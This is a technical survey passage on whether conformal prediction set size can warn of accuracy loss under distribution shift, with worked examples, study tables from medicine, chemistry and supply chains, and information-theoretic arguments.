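The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on average for source inputs. The fit uses no unfamiliar inputs, and dividing by a constant can't stop the logit gap from growing. In the two-class example, with a temperature of 2, the network reaches 99.8% confidence at six times the original distance instead of three.

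For some scores, temperature scaling doesn't change the sets, provided that the threshold is recomputed on the source data afterwards. Siahkali and colleagues' score is a difference between logits, so a temperature of 2 halves both the scores and the threshold, and the sets contain the same labels as before on source and shifted data. No temperature could have changed their fixed-threshold results. Two-class LAC sets don't change either, because each label's probability depends only on the logit gap and scaling preserves the order of the gaps.

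With more classes, LAC sets can change, but in practice they change very little. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* fitted a temperature to each of six networks and recomputed the thresholds for a 90% target. These are three of the results, on unshifted images.

| Images and network | Fitted temperature | LAC: before, after | APS: before, after | RAPS: before, after |
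|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.3, 11.1 | 2.7, 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.3, 9.1 | 2.9, 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 | 0.98, 1.05 |

All the fitted temperatures are above 1, so the networks had been overconfident. Correcting this enlarged the APS and RAPS sets. The paper's explanation is that hard calibration images determine the threshold. The probabilities for these images are already spread out, so the correction lowers their running totals less than those of a typical image with one dominant label. More of the typical image's labels therefore fit under the new threshold. For the CIFAR-100 network, about a third of the sets grew and about half stayed the same size.

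Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same with six calibration methods. On CIFAR-100, all six brought confidence closer to accuracy and enlarged the average APS set, from 4.9 labels to between 6.7 and 12.5. For another network on ImageNet, lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from 20 labels to 5. They saw no clear effect on LAC. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found a negligible effect on LAC, and found that the effect on set sizes depends on whether the fitted temperature sharpens or softens the probabilities.

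Small APS sets can therefore result partly from overconfidence, even on source data. Temperature scaling matters more for methods that estimate accuracy from average confidence, because they use the actual values of the probabilities.

### Scores that react to unfamiliar inputs

One answer to these problems is to use the information that the softmax throws away. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use a quantity called the free energy, F. At a temperature of 1, its negative is

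$$-F(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

where z_k is the logit of class k. This is close to the largest logit when one label dominates. For the photographs of the cat and the bridge it is about 12 and 2, so it separates two inputs that have identical probabilities. For the two CIFAR-100 images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, it was 32.5 and 14.1.

They multiply each APS or RAPS score by a smoothed version of this number. A low value shrinks the scores for all labels, so more of them fall below the threshold. This is equivalent to giving each input its own threshold, which would be about 2.3 times as high for the misclassified CIFAR-100 image as for the correctly classified one.

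To test the method on unfamiliar inputs, they calibrated a network on CIFAR-100 and applied it to Places365, a dataset of scene photographs that belong to none of the network's classes.

| Score and target | Ordinary score: CIFAR-100 | Ordinary score: Places365 | Energy-based score: CIFAR-100 | Energy-based score: Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS, 90% | 3.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 86.8 |
| APS, 95% | 6.9 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 93.4 |
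| RAPS, 90% | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| RAPS, 95% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 9.1 |

The energy-based APS sets contain most of the hundred labels on the unfamiliar photographs and are no larger than before on familiar ones. An APS score can't exceed 1, so once an input's own threshold passes 1, every label is included, which probably explains the very large average sizes. RAPS adds a penalty that keeps increasing with rank, so its sets grow much less. Ordinary APS sets also doubled in size here, so set size already signaled the shift, and the energy term made that signal stronger.

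This test has no correct answers, so it can't show whether the sets grow in step with a gradual loss of accuracy on known classes. The energy is also unreliable if the largest logit grows with distance from the training data, because −F then grows too, which makes a very distant input look more familiar.

Distance-based scores avoid that weakness by measuring how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) compared several kinds of score on the spectra of supernovae and other short-lived events in the sky. Its classifier sorts spectra into seven classes with 87% accuracy. The test was to detect 289 spectra of rare, peculiar or unlisted types at a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary spectra.

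| Scores used | Rare spectra detected |
|---|---|
| Softmax and logits, including energy | 22 of 289 (8%) |
| Density of similar training examples | 80 (28%) |
| Distance from training examples | 86 (30%) |
| All 16 scores, combined by a trained model | 99 (34%) |
| The same, after training the network on other rare spectra | 238 (82%) |

The energy score and the other scores based on the network's outputs did poorly here. Distance worked almost four times as well but still missed 70% of the rare spectra. The large improvement came from training on examples of rare spectra, and an operator who faces an unexpected shift won't have such examples.

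Siahkali and colleagues tested two methods that adapt to unfamiliar images without needing their labels, on data where accuracy falls. Their own method calibrates on the model's predictions for the noisy images, but replaces the prediction with a random label wherever the model is unsure. Random labels usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. An earlier method, WQLCP, trains a second network to reproduce source images. If this network reproduces the new images badly, WQLCP multiplies all the classifier's probabilities by a constant, so more labels clear the cut-off. The table gives the average set size, with coverage in brackets.

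| Images | Noise strength | Random labels where unsure | WQLCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.97 (90%) | 8.2 (100%) |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 2.65 (76%) | 8.8 (99%) |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 2.27 (53%) | 8.9 (97%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 1.46 (90%) | 3.5 (99%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 3.84 (91%) | 5.0 (95%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 4.84 (78%) | 5.8 (85%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 15.2 (93%) | 37.9 (99%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 22.1 (92%) | 43.3 (98%) |
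| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 24.6 (86%) | 46.1 (95%) |

On CIFAR-10, where the fixed-threshold average barely changed, average set size rises clearly under both methods. The random-label method fails at the last step on MNIST, where its average falls as coverage drops from 76% to 53%. It depends on the model being unsure, so it can't detect confident errors. WQLCP's average rises at every step on all three datasets because it doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence to detect the shift. But its MNIST sets already contain eight of the ten digits at the mildest noise in the table, so they have little room to grow as the noise gets worse.

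## What happens when the hospital, the period or the mix of subgroups changes?

A deployed model may be used on the same kinds of people but in different proportions. Suppose 90% of a clinic's source patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the mix later becomes 50/50 with no change within either group. Group A has an average set size of 1.1 and an accuracy of 95%. The table shows three possibilities for group B.

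| Group B: size | Group B: accuracy | Overall size: 90/10 mix | Overall size: 50/50 mix | Overall accuracy: 90/10 mix | Overall accuracy: 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 80% | 1.15 | 1.35 | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 1.09 | 1.05 | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| 1.6 | 95% | 1.15 | 1.35 | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, average set size rises as accuracy falls, so the monitoring proposal works. In the second, accuracy at the clinic falls by 14 points, but average set size also falls slightly. In the third, average set size rises by the same amount as in the first, but accuracy doesn't change, so the alarm is false.

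If group B's share of the patients grows by d, then

$$\Delta\,\text{size} = d\,(\text{size}_B - \text{size}_A), \qquad \Delta\,\text{accuracy} = d\,(\text{accuracy}_B - \text{accuracy}_A).$$

Average set size therefore rises as accuracy falls only if the less accurate group has larger sets, meaning that the model's predictions are less confident for that group.

The case in the second row can occur even when coverage on source data is good. If every set in group B has one label, coverage in that group is 60%. With 96% coverage in group A, overall coverage is 92.4% on the source mix but 78% on the new mix.

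Subpopulation shift is unusual in that an operator can check for this problem before deployment. Both groups already appear in the labelled source data, so the operator can compute each group's set size and accuracy and see which row applies. If the incoming records also show who belongs to which group, the operator can estimate accuracy without set sizes by weighting each group's source accuracy by its new share. The operator can't do the check for groups that nobody recorded, which are the groups for which a set-size monitor is most useful.

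In Kasa and Taylor's plant photographs, rare species had larger sets and lower accuracy than common ones, which fits the first row. There is less evidence about groups of people. In the hospital transfers that Tuwani and Beam studied, standard conformal sets for the mortality task reached 90% coverage in only one of six ethnic groups, but a group's coverage doesn't show whether its sets are large or small.

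*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* includes two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real population shifts. One involves detecting toxic online comments as the identity groups involved change, and the other uses Amazon reviews from different users and times. The paper also tests an income model trained on people under 50 and applied to people aged 50 and over. Coverage rose by 0.7 points on the comments but fell by 0.4 points on the reviews and 1.4 points on the incomes. These shifts suit a test of the proposal, but the paper reports coverage for them and not set size. Because so little coverage was lost, set size results would mainly have tested for false alarms.

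### A new device or a new data source

The clearest clinical success for average set size comes from skin lesions. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier on 11,259 dermoscopic images (skin photographs taken through a magnifying instrument) from two collections. They then applied it to 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil. The classifier chooses between melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), ordinary moles and benign keratosis. They fixed a separate LAC threshold for each diagnosis on the source data, with a 90% coverage target. The figures are averages over five training runs.

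| | Source images | Smartphone images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 66.0% |
| Coverage | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Average set size | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| Share of one-label sets | 51% | 26% |
| Accuracy on images with one-label sets | 90% | 65% |

The average set size rose by 0.33 labels, well above its standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.04 on source images and 0.11 on smartphone images. An operator without true labels would have had good reason to investigate.

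After the change, set size was almost useless for telling which patients' predictions were wrong. On the smartphone images, accuracy was 65% for one-label sets and 66% for all images. Set size ranked wrong predictions above right ones with an AUROC of 0.62 on source images and 0.56 on smartphone images, where 0.50 is chance. The model's confidence fell overall, which raised the average set size, but it did not fall specifically on the images the model got wrong.

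The smartphone collection also had a very different mix of diagnoses. Ordinary moles made up 70% of the source images and 18% of the new ones, while basal cell carcinoma went from 5% to 61%. Based on the accuracy for each diagnosis, the new mix alone would have lowered overall accuracy from 82% to about 79%. The other 13 points came from worse performance within the diagnoses. When Shakir and colleagues drew equal numbers of each diagnosis from both collections, the gap in macro-F1, a score that gives each diagnosis equal weight, narrowed only from 19 points to 15.

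The rise in set size can't be split in the same way, because set size isn't reported by diagnosis. If carcinomas already had large sets in the source data, much of the rise could come from the larger share of carcinomas. The rise would still have correctly signalled a loss of accuracy, but it would mainly have reflected the change in mix, which accounted for the smaller part of that loss.

The results by patient age may be an example of the unfavourable case. On the smartphone images, accuracy was 78% for patients under 40, 54% for those aged 40 to 59 and 65% for older patients. The model's confidence was also least reliable in the middle group, where it differed from accuracy by an average of 19 points, compared with 7 and 10 in the other two. These averages don't show whether confidence was above or below accuracy, so they don't establish that the model was overconfident in that group or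 that its sets were too small.

A drug safety study found the opposite of the skin lesion result. Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-aware molecular screening for drug-induced liver injury in predictive toxicology*, trained a model on 475 molecules to predict which ones damage the liver. They kept molecules with the same scaffold (the core skeleton of rings and links) in the same part of the data, so the test molecules always had unfamiliar scaffolds. They then tested models trained this way on two outside collections, DILIst and DILIrank 2.0, which shared no scaffolds with the original 475 molecules. The conformal sets use LAC with a 90% target.

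| Test molecules | AUROC | Coverage | Average set size | One-label sets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffolds, same collection | 0.86 | 93.7% | 1.52 | 87% |
| DILIst (140 molecules) | 0.60 | 83.4% | 1.53 | 65% |
| DILIrank 2.0 (216 molecules) | 0.60 | 75.7% | 1.43 | 57% |

New scaffolds alone did no visible harm, since coverage stayed above its target. The harm appeared when the collection changed. An AUROC of 0.60 means that the model ranks a harmful molecule above a harmless one only 60% of the time, yet average set size stayed the same on DILIst and fell slightly on DILIrank. Neither difference in set size was distinguishable from the variation between the five trained models, which had standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.14, so a monitor based on average set size would not have detected the problem.

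The last column can be calculated from the others. There are two classes and Jin and colleagues saw no empty sets at this target, so the share of two-label sets is the average size minus 1. Two-label sets always contain the right answer, and the rest of the coverage comes from one-label sets. On DILIst, 65% of one-label sets were right, while calling every molecule in that collection harmful would have been right 66% of the time.

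The model stayed about as confident as before, even though it had little ability to tell harmful molecules from the others. On DILIrank, its probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.348, worse than the 0.249 from giving every molecule a probability equal to the share of harmful ones. A model with correct probabilities and equally little ability to tell the molecules apart would have given most of them a probability near that share. Most sets would then have contained both labels, and the average set size would have been close to 2.

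Jin and colleagues also tried a rule that accounts for chemical novelty. They split the calibration molecules into two halves by their similarity to the training molecules and computed a threshold for each half. A new molecule gets the higher of the overall threshold and the one for its half. This enlarged the average set to 1.60 on the original collection, 1.66 on DILIst and 1.53 on DILIrank. The average was still lower on DILIrank than on the original collection, and coverage on DILIrank was 80%, so set size was not a reliable warning here even with a direct measure of novelty.

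These two studies can't show why the skin model became less confident and the liver model did not, because they differ in too many ways. The skin model had far more training data and four classes instead of two, and the two models' inputs had nothing in common.

Some of the liver model's errors may also come from the labels. Before filtering, the two outside collections had 89 molecules in common, five of which had opposite labels. If sources use different standards for what counts as harmful, that alone can lower a model's accuracy when it is applied to a new source. Set size can't reflect this loss because it doesn't depend on the true labels.

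### Averages without a baseline

Several medical studies report small sets and poor coverage at a new site but omit the comparison needed for monitoring. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) used gene activity to sort pancreatic tumours into two subtypes. They developed the model on 140 tumours and tested it on 150 from another cohort, using four conformal methods. With a 95% coverage target, average set size ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 and coverage from 78% to 85%.

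The study reports no set sizes for the original cohort, so these results can't show whether the average rose or fell. The accuracy loss may also have been small, since the model's AUROC was 0.959 in cross-validation on the original cohort and 0.938 on the new one. One of the four methods gave every patient exactly one label, so its coverage of 85.3% is also the model's accuracy. About one patient in seven had the wrong label, even though an average set size of 1.00 looks like certainty.

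Yasar and colleagues blame the low coverage mainly on the change of cohort, but at the 95% target the size of the calibration sample seems to matter just as much. Three of the four methods computed a separate threshold for each subtype, and the smaller subtype had only nine calibration patients. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for a subtype takes at least 19, unless its label is included in every set. When they raised the number of calibration patients in the smaller subtype to 30, coverage rose to 93.3%, and the share of patients with an empty or two-label set rose from 0.7% to 20%. At targets of 90% and 80%, coverage was still only 82% and 77%, so the change of cohort probably had some effect as well. This matters for monitoring because recomputing a threshold can change the sets a great deal even when the patients and the model stay the same.

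An average set size below the coverage target proves that coverage is too low, even without a baseline, because coverage can't exceed average set size. One of the methods, which reuses its calibration data through cross-validation, had an average set size of 0.89 with a 90% target and 0.74 with an 80% target. Its actual coverage was 76% and 71%. With a 95% target, its coverage was 78%, but its average set size was 0.953, just too high to prove a shortfall.

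Tuwani and Beam's hospital transfers have a different limitation, because the average set size is taken over all of them. For the mortality task, standard conformal sets contained 1.31 labels on average, while coverage fell short of its target by 1 to 30 points, depending on the pair of hospitals. The overall average can't show whether the sets were larger where the model did worse.

Their second method produced larger sets, averaging 1.64, and missed its coverage target in only 5% of evaluations instead of 63%. It reweights the calibration data to resemble each new hospital's patients, which changes the threshold, so it does not test the monitoring proposal. Yasar and colleagues also changed the threshold when they recalibrated on labelled tumours from the new cohort, so that part of their study does not test the proposal either. Lu and colleagues' tests on mammograms, skin images and pathology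 slides concern a different use, which is estimating accuracy from conformal results.

A new site may also use a different list of labels. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise nine types of blood cell. It was about 99% accurate on patients from the original collection. For an outside test, they had to merge its nine outputs into five categories, and accuracy was 94%. Merging labels can shrink prediction sets by itself. A set containing band and segmented neutrophils, two forms of the same cell, has two labels under the old list and one under the new. An operator would therefore have to merge the labels in the source data too and compute a new baseline.

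### Supply chains before and during the pandemic

The strongest evidence about a change of period comes from *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, which studied eight classification tasks in one supply-chain dataset spanning the COVID-19 pandemic. Each task was to predict a detail of a sales order, such as the payment terms or the plant that supplies an item. The tree-based models were trained on orders placed before February 2020. Half of the orders from February to July 2020 were used to calibrate APS sets with a 90% coverage target, and orders placed after July were used for testing. The study repeated this with 50 random seeds.

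Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 points. Three of the eight tasks failed almost completely, although all eight went through the same period. When the comparison stayed within 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by two points or less in every task.

Tests for changes in the inputs would not have singled out the three failing tasks, because they detected a shift in all eight and the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage, with correlations of 0.19 at most. In two of the failing tasks, the model relied most on the sales document number, and hardly any document numbers from the training period appeared again later.

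The choice of model mattered as much as the period. For predicting the shipping condition, coverage fell by 72 percentage points with LightGBM, the main method, but by only 1 point with CatBoost, another method based on decision trees. For predicting the shipping point, coverage fell by 19 points with LightGBM and 62 with CatBoost. An operator therefore could not have identified the tasks at risk from the date or the dataset.

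Set size might have done better, though the study doesn't list average set sizes for each task. It concludes that the sets shrank in the failing tasks. Its entropy figures are consistent with this, because APS sets at a fixed threshold usually grow and shrink with entropy.

| Task | Coverage: February–July | Coverage: after July | Change in entropy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
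| Payment terms | 91% | 14% | −1.98 | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition | 94% | 22% | −0.75 | +11.9 |
| Sales group | 84% | 12% | −1.27 | +1.0 |
| Shipping point | 91% | 73% | +0.47 | +13.1 |
| Trade terms, by item | 95% | 84% | not given | +63.4 |
| Plant | 92% | 81% | +0.18 | −8.7 |
| Trade terms, by order | 96% | 87% | +0.36 | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.03 | −0.2 |

Entropy fell in the three failing tasks and rose in the other four for which the study gives a figure. If average set size moved the same way, the usual alarm, which goes off when size rises, would have missed all three failures and might have gone off for the milder cases. An alarm for any large change, up or down, could have caught the failures.

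According to the study, accuracy rose in all three failing tasks, so shrinking sets would have been the correct signal for an operator who cares only about accuracy. But these reported gains may be losses. The study labels the accuracy column as a drop, yet defines it as later accuracy minus earlier accuracy and describes a positive value as an improvement. A gain of 63 points in one task during a pandemic is also hard to believe. If the positive numbers are really losses, sets shrank while accuracy fell, and the monitoring proposal failed in the three tasks where coverage fell most.

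If the gains are real, the study's description of these models as "confidently wrong" can't be the whole explanation. Empty sets would fit the figures better. The strict form of APS produces empty sets for the most confident inputs, so a model that becomes more confident can lose coverage on predictions it gets right. For the shipping condition, the average score of the true label rose from 0.54 to 0.98, which could mean that the model ranked the true label low or ranked it first with near certainty.

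The share of empty sets and the top probabilities would help distinguish these explanations. If most sets were empty and most top probabilities were close to 1, the threshold was rejecting the model's most confident predictions. Checking a small sample of those predictions against the true labels would show whether accuracy had fallen.

The study also tested a method that keeps adjusting the threshold as true labels arrive. This restored much of the lost coverage, but for the sales group the sets grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible labels. Those large sets don't support the monitoring proposal, because the method needs the true labels.

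## Does set size carry information that the model's scores do not?

With a fixed threshold, the size of a prediction set depends only on the model's scores for that input, but different scores can produce sets of the same size. If the LAC cut-off is 0.30, a two-label set could come from probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 or from 0.36 and 0.33.

Set size is computed from the model's scores, so it can't contain more information about the true label than the scores do. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. The same is true of the average set size over a batch. Randomised APS also uses a random number, but that number is unrelated to the label and can only add noise.

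This part of the sceptical argument is a theorem. A stronger version, which is true only in some cases, is that set size is just the model's confidence in different units, so monitoring it can't reveal anything that monitoring confidence would not.

### Where the monotone-transform argument holds

A strictly monotone transform changes a set of numbers but keeps their order. Hanselle, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction without Nonconformity Scores*, start from the observation that such a transform of the nonconformity score leaves every prediction set unchanged, because "it is only the ordering of the scores that matters". *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) gives a short proof for an increasing transform g:

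1. Applying g to the calibration scores keeps their order, so the new threshold is g(q̂).
2. A label now enters the set if g(s) ≤ g(q̂).
3. Because g is strictly increasing, this happens exactly when s ≤ q̂.

Squaring the animal classifier's LAC scores, for example, changes the threshold from 0.70 to 0.49. The scores of photograph B's labels change from 0.52, 0.59, 0.92 and 0.97 to 0.27, 0.35, 0.85 and 0.94, so the set is still {cat, dog}.

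The proof requires a new threshold for the squared scores. If an operator squared the scores but kept the old threshold of 0.70, the sets would include every label with a probability of at least 0.17, and photograph C would go from an empty set to all four labels. The proof also shows only that two versions of a score give the same sets, so it doesn't establish that set size ranks inputs as confidence does.

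The ranking claim is correct for conformal p-values when each input has a single score. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) shows that, without ties, these p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores. A higher nonconformity score never gets a higher p-value, although two different scores can get the same one. With the animal classifier's nine calibration scores, scores of 0.21 and 0.27 both give a p-value of 0.5 because no calibration score lies between them.

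Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) state the argument most clearly in *ConformalGuard*, writing that deterministic conformal p-values "do not create new discrimination or split ties". They tested this on emails that three language models had scored for suspiciousness, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. In the table, "caught" is the share of phishing and spam emails that each threshold flagged.

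| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false alarms | Caught | Conformal threshold: false alarms | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal method kept false alarms below 1% by setting a stricter boundary between two existing scores, and it caught fewer bad emails as a result. An ordinary threshold at the same boundary would have flagged the same emails. With GPT-4o's ten scores, no other boundary came closer to the 1% target while staying below it.

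Bista and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every email three times with random sampling and averaged the results. Compared with a single random run, averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%. The conformal step was the same, so the improvement came from better scores.

### Whole-number sizes lose detail

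With two classes, LAC set size is a step function of the top probability, as shown earlier. Ranking by set size is always consistent with ranking by confidence, but it produces many ties because set size takes only two values at any one threshold.

*Conformal C2ST* (2025) includes a lemma that the best possible AUROC for telling two groups apart comes from ranking inputs by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is in one group than in the other. Another score does equally well only if it is a strictly increasing function of that ratio. When the groups are right and wrong predictions, a calibrated two-class model's confidence is such a function. Replacing confidence with a step function of it, such as set size, therefore generally lowers the AUROC.

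Suppose a calibrated two-class model gives its top label probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.55 equally often. Confidence separates right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.73. With a cut-off of τ = 0.30, the first two groups get one-label sets and the others get two-label sets, and set size has an AUROC of 0.70. With τ = 0.10, only the most confident group gets one-label sets, and the AUROC drops to 0.63. Using set size instead of confidence can therefore lower the AUROC by a little or a lot, depending on the cut-off.

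*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) points out that set size can convey only K levels of uncertainty for K classes (K + 1 if empty sets count), which may hide small differences in confidence. Earlier work on the same dataset had used two types of galaxy. Walls, Barry and colleagues added a third, a hybrid of the two, partly to give set size more levels, although only 34 of the 1,256 galaxies were hybrids.

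They also tried a continuous measure, conformal confidence, which is the coverage level at which a set grows from one label to two. It avoids the ties but depends only on the second label's score and ignores how far ahead the top label is.

Both measures correlated only weakly with the uncertainty from a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible weights. Walls and colleagues suggest that the two approaches capture different aspects of uncertainty. That may be right, but the Bayesian network was a separate model, so the weak correlation doesn't show that set size adds information to the scores of the model that produced the sets.

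### With three or more classes, size is not a function of confidence

The stronger version of the sceptical argument fails when there are more than two classes, because set size then also depends on the probabilities below the highest. These four outputs come from a four-class model with a LAC cut-off of 0.30.

| Softmax probabilities | Top probability | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50 | 2 |
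| 0.50, 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.45 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same top probability but different set sizes, so set size is not a function of the top probability. In the last two rows, the more confident output has the larger set. If the probabilities are correct, the model is right 60% of the time on inputs like the third and 45% of the time on inputs like the fourth, so a shift from the third kind to the fourth would lower accuracy by 15 percentage points and halve the average set size.

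Set size can therefore show whether the model has a serious second or third candidate, which average confidence does not. Whether that helps depends on how reliable the lower probabilities are. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) tested this on ImageNet with a score that keeps the highest softmax probabilities and replaces the rest with a term based on rank. For ResNeXt101, keeping the top five probabilities gave an average set size of 2.42 labels, while keeping only the top one gave 1.80. The paper argues that the top probability already reflects how difficult an image is, and that the lower ones are unreliable and mostly enlarge the sets.

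### Averages can disagree even with two classes

A monitor compares batch averages, and a monotone transform of the individual scores can change their order. The next table shows four batches from a two-class model that is calibrated, so its accuracy equals its average confidence. With τ = 0.30, a set has two labels when the top probability is 0.70 or less.

| Batch | Top probabilities | Accuracy | Average set size |
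|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.80 | 80% | 1.0 |
| B | half 0.95, half 0.65 | 80% | 1.5 |
| C | half 0.99, half 0.69 | 84% | 1.5 |
| D | all 0.71 | 71% | 1.0 |

Moving from batch A to batch B raises the average set size by half, while accuracy stays at 80%. Moving from A to D lowers accuracy by 9 points but leaves the average set size at 1.0. Moving from C to D lowers accuracy by 13 points and makes the sets smaller. Average set size therefore doesn't determine accuracy even when the model is perfectly calibrated, whereas average confidence equals accuracy in all four batches.

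The reason is that average set size depends only on how many inputs fall on each side of one cut-off. Average confidence can be recovered from average set sizes, but it takes the whole range of cut-offs from 0 to one half:

$$\text{average confidence} = \tfrac32 - \int_0^{1/2} \text{average size}(\tau)\, d\tau.$$

Zhang and Bates prove a related result for any number of classes. Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much the inputs reveal about the labels, equals a measure based on set size and missed labels, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The sets from a single threshold give only one of the values in that average.

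Losing detail can sometimes help. Suppose a harmless change in lighting lowers the top probability from 0.99 to 0.93 on inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Average confidence falls by 6 points, which is a false alarm, but average set size stays at 1.0. The data processing inequality compares set size with the best possible use of all the scores. Average confidence is only one summary of those scores, so experiments are needed to find out which of the two is the better warning.

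### The threshold contains information from labels

Supporters of conformal prediction can reply that q̂ comes from true labels, unlike the raw scores. Angelopoulos and Bates make this point about softmax outputs, writing that "we used the holdout set to adjust for their deficiencies".

The adjustment can be substantial. Suppose a two-class model always gives its top label a probability of 0.99 but is right only 80% of the time. Its average confidence overstates its accuracy by 19 percentage points. The true label's conformal score is 0.01 on 80% of the calibration inputs and 0.99 on the rest. With a 90% coverage target, the threshold is therefore 0.99, and every set contains both labels. The average set size of 2 correctly reflects that the model can't meet the target with one label per input.

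But if a shift lowers this model's accuracy from 80% to 50% without changing its probabilities, the average set size is still 2. The threshold is one number applied to every input, and it contains information about the source labels but none about the labels after the shift. An operator could have used the same source labels for temperature scaling, which would have brought the average confidence down to 80%. A fair comparison of set size and average confidence has to give both methods the labelled source data.

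Another defence is that the result is easy to interpret. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) makes this case for p-values in particle physics. A p-value shows how rare a detector's anomaly score is among ordinary background events, which the raw score doesn't show. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) similarly argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that p-values are useful because they have the same interpretation for any score.

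Set size is easier to interpret, since a doctor can act on a list of two possible diagnoses more easily than on an entropy of 0.6. Cresswell and colleagues add that well-designed conformal sets are smaller on average than fixed-length lists with the same coverage. These are good reasons to show people prediction sets, but they matter less for monitoring, because an average of 1.5 labels means different things for different models, scores and coverage targets. *Quantifying Deep Learning Model Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2023) also describes set size as unreliable when it is the only measure of uncertainty, because a set may not contain the true label.

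### Better scores can add information

Regression, where the model predicts a number, is an extreme case. The usual score is the distance between the prediction and the true value, and the prediction set is an interval that extends by the threshold q̂ on either side of the prediction. If q̂ is fixed, every interval has the same width, so the average width does not change when the inputs do.

Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, studies how such a method turns predictions into full probability distributions and concludes that "conformal supplies the leveling and nothing else," so all other information must come from the underlying model. Cotton limits this result to scores of this kind and excludes methods that adapt to the input, so the result doesn't apply to LAC or APS. Cotton also grants that a conformal wrapper is useful in classification, where ready-made probabilities are often badly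 calibrated.

Set size can be more informative than the softmax when the sets are built from a different score. For example, Akhavan Attar and colleagues added an energy term to APS that restores information the softmax discards. Novello and colleagues built prediction sets from scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. One of these scores outperformed the classical conformal score. It was based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data while allowing for the data's spread. They describe out-of-distribution detection as the field that designs scores and conformal prediction as the field that interprets them.

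Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with question-answering language models in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. Their score adds up how much seeing the question reduces the model's uncertainty about an answer at each layer of the network, then combines the total with how often the model gives that answer in repeated attempts. They argue that a score based only on the final output can blur distinctions that are still visible inside the network.

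They compared the new score with output-based scores on the same candidate answers, using the same conformal procedure, so any difference came from the score. The new score gave a better trade-off between set size and error rate, most clearly when they calibrated on one subject and tested on another. Consistent with the data processing inequality, these sets can reflect information that the softmax lacks, but no more than the new scores contain, and an operator could monitor those scores directly.

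### What theory says about size and uncertainty

The remaining defence of set size is that theorems connect it to uncertainty. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) proves several bounds on the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. It is 0 bits if the input determines the label and 2 bits if the input leaves four equally likely labels.

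Their simplest bound adapts Fano's inequality, a classical result about errors in communication. It can be understood as the cost of identifying the true label in two steps:

1. State whether the label is in the prediction set. If it is missing with probability α, this takes h(α) = −α log α − (1−α) log(1−α) bits on average.
2. Name the label. This takes at most log|C| bits if it is in the set, and log(K − |C|) bits if it is one of the other labels.

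The entropy can't exceed the total. Replacing the individual set sizes with their average gives a looser bound. With a large calibration sample, it is

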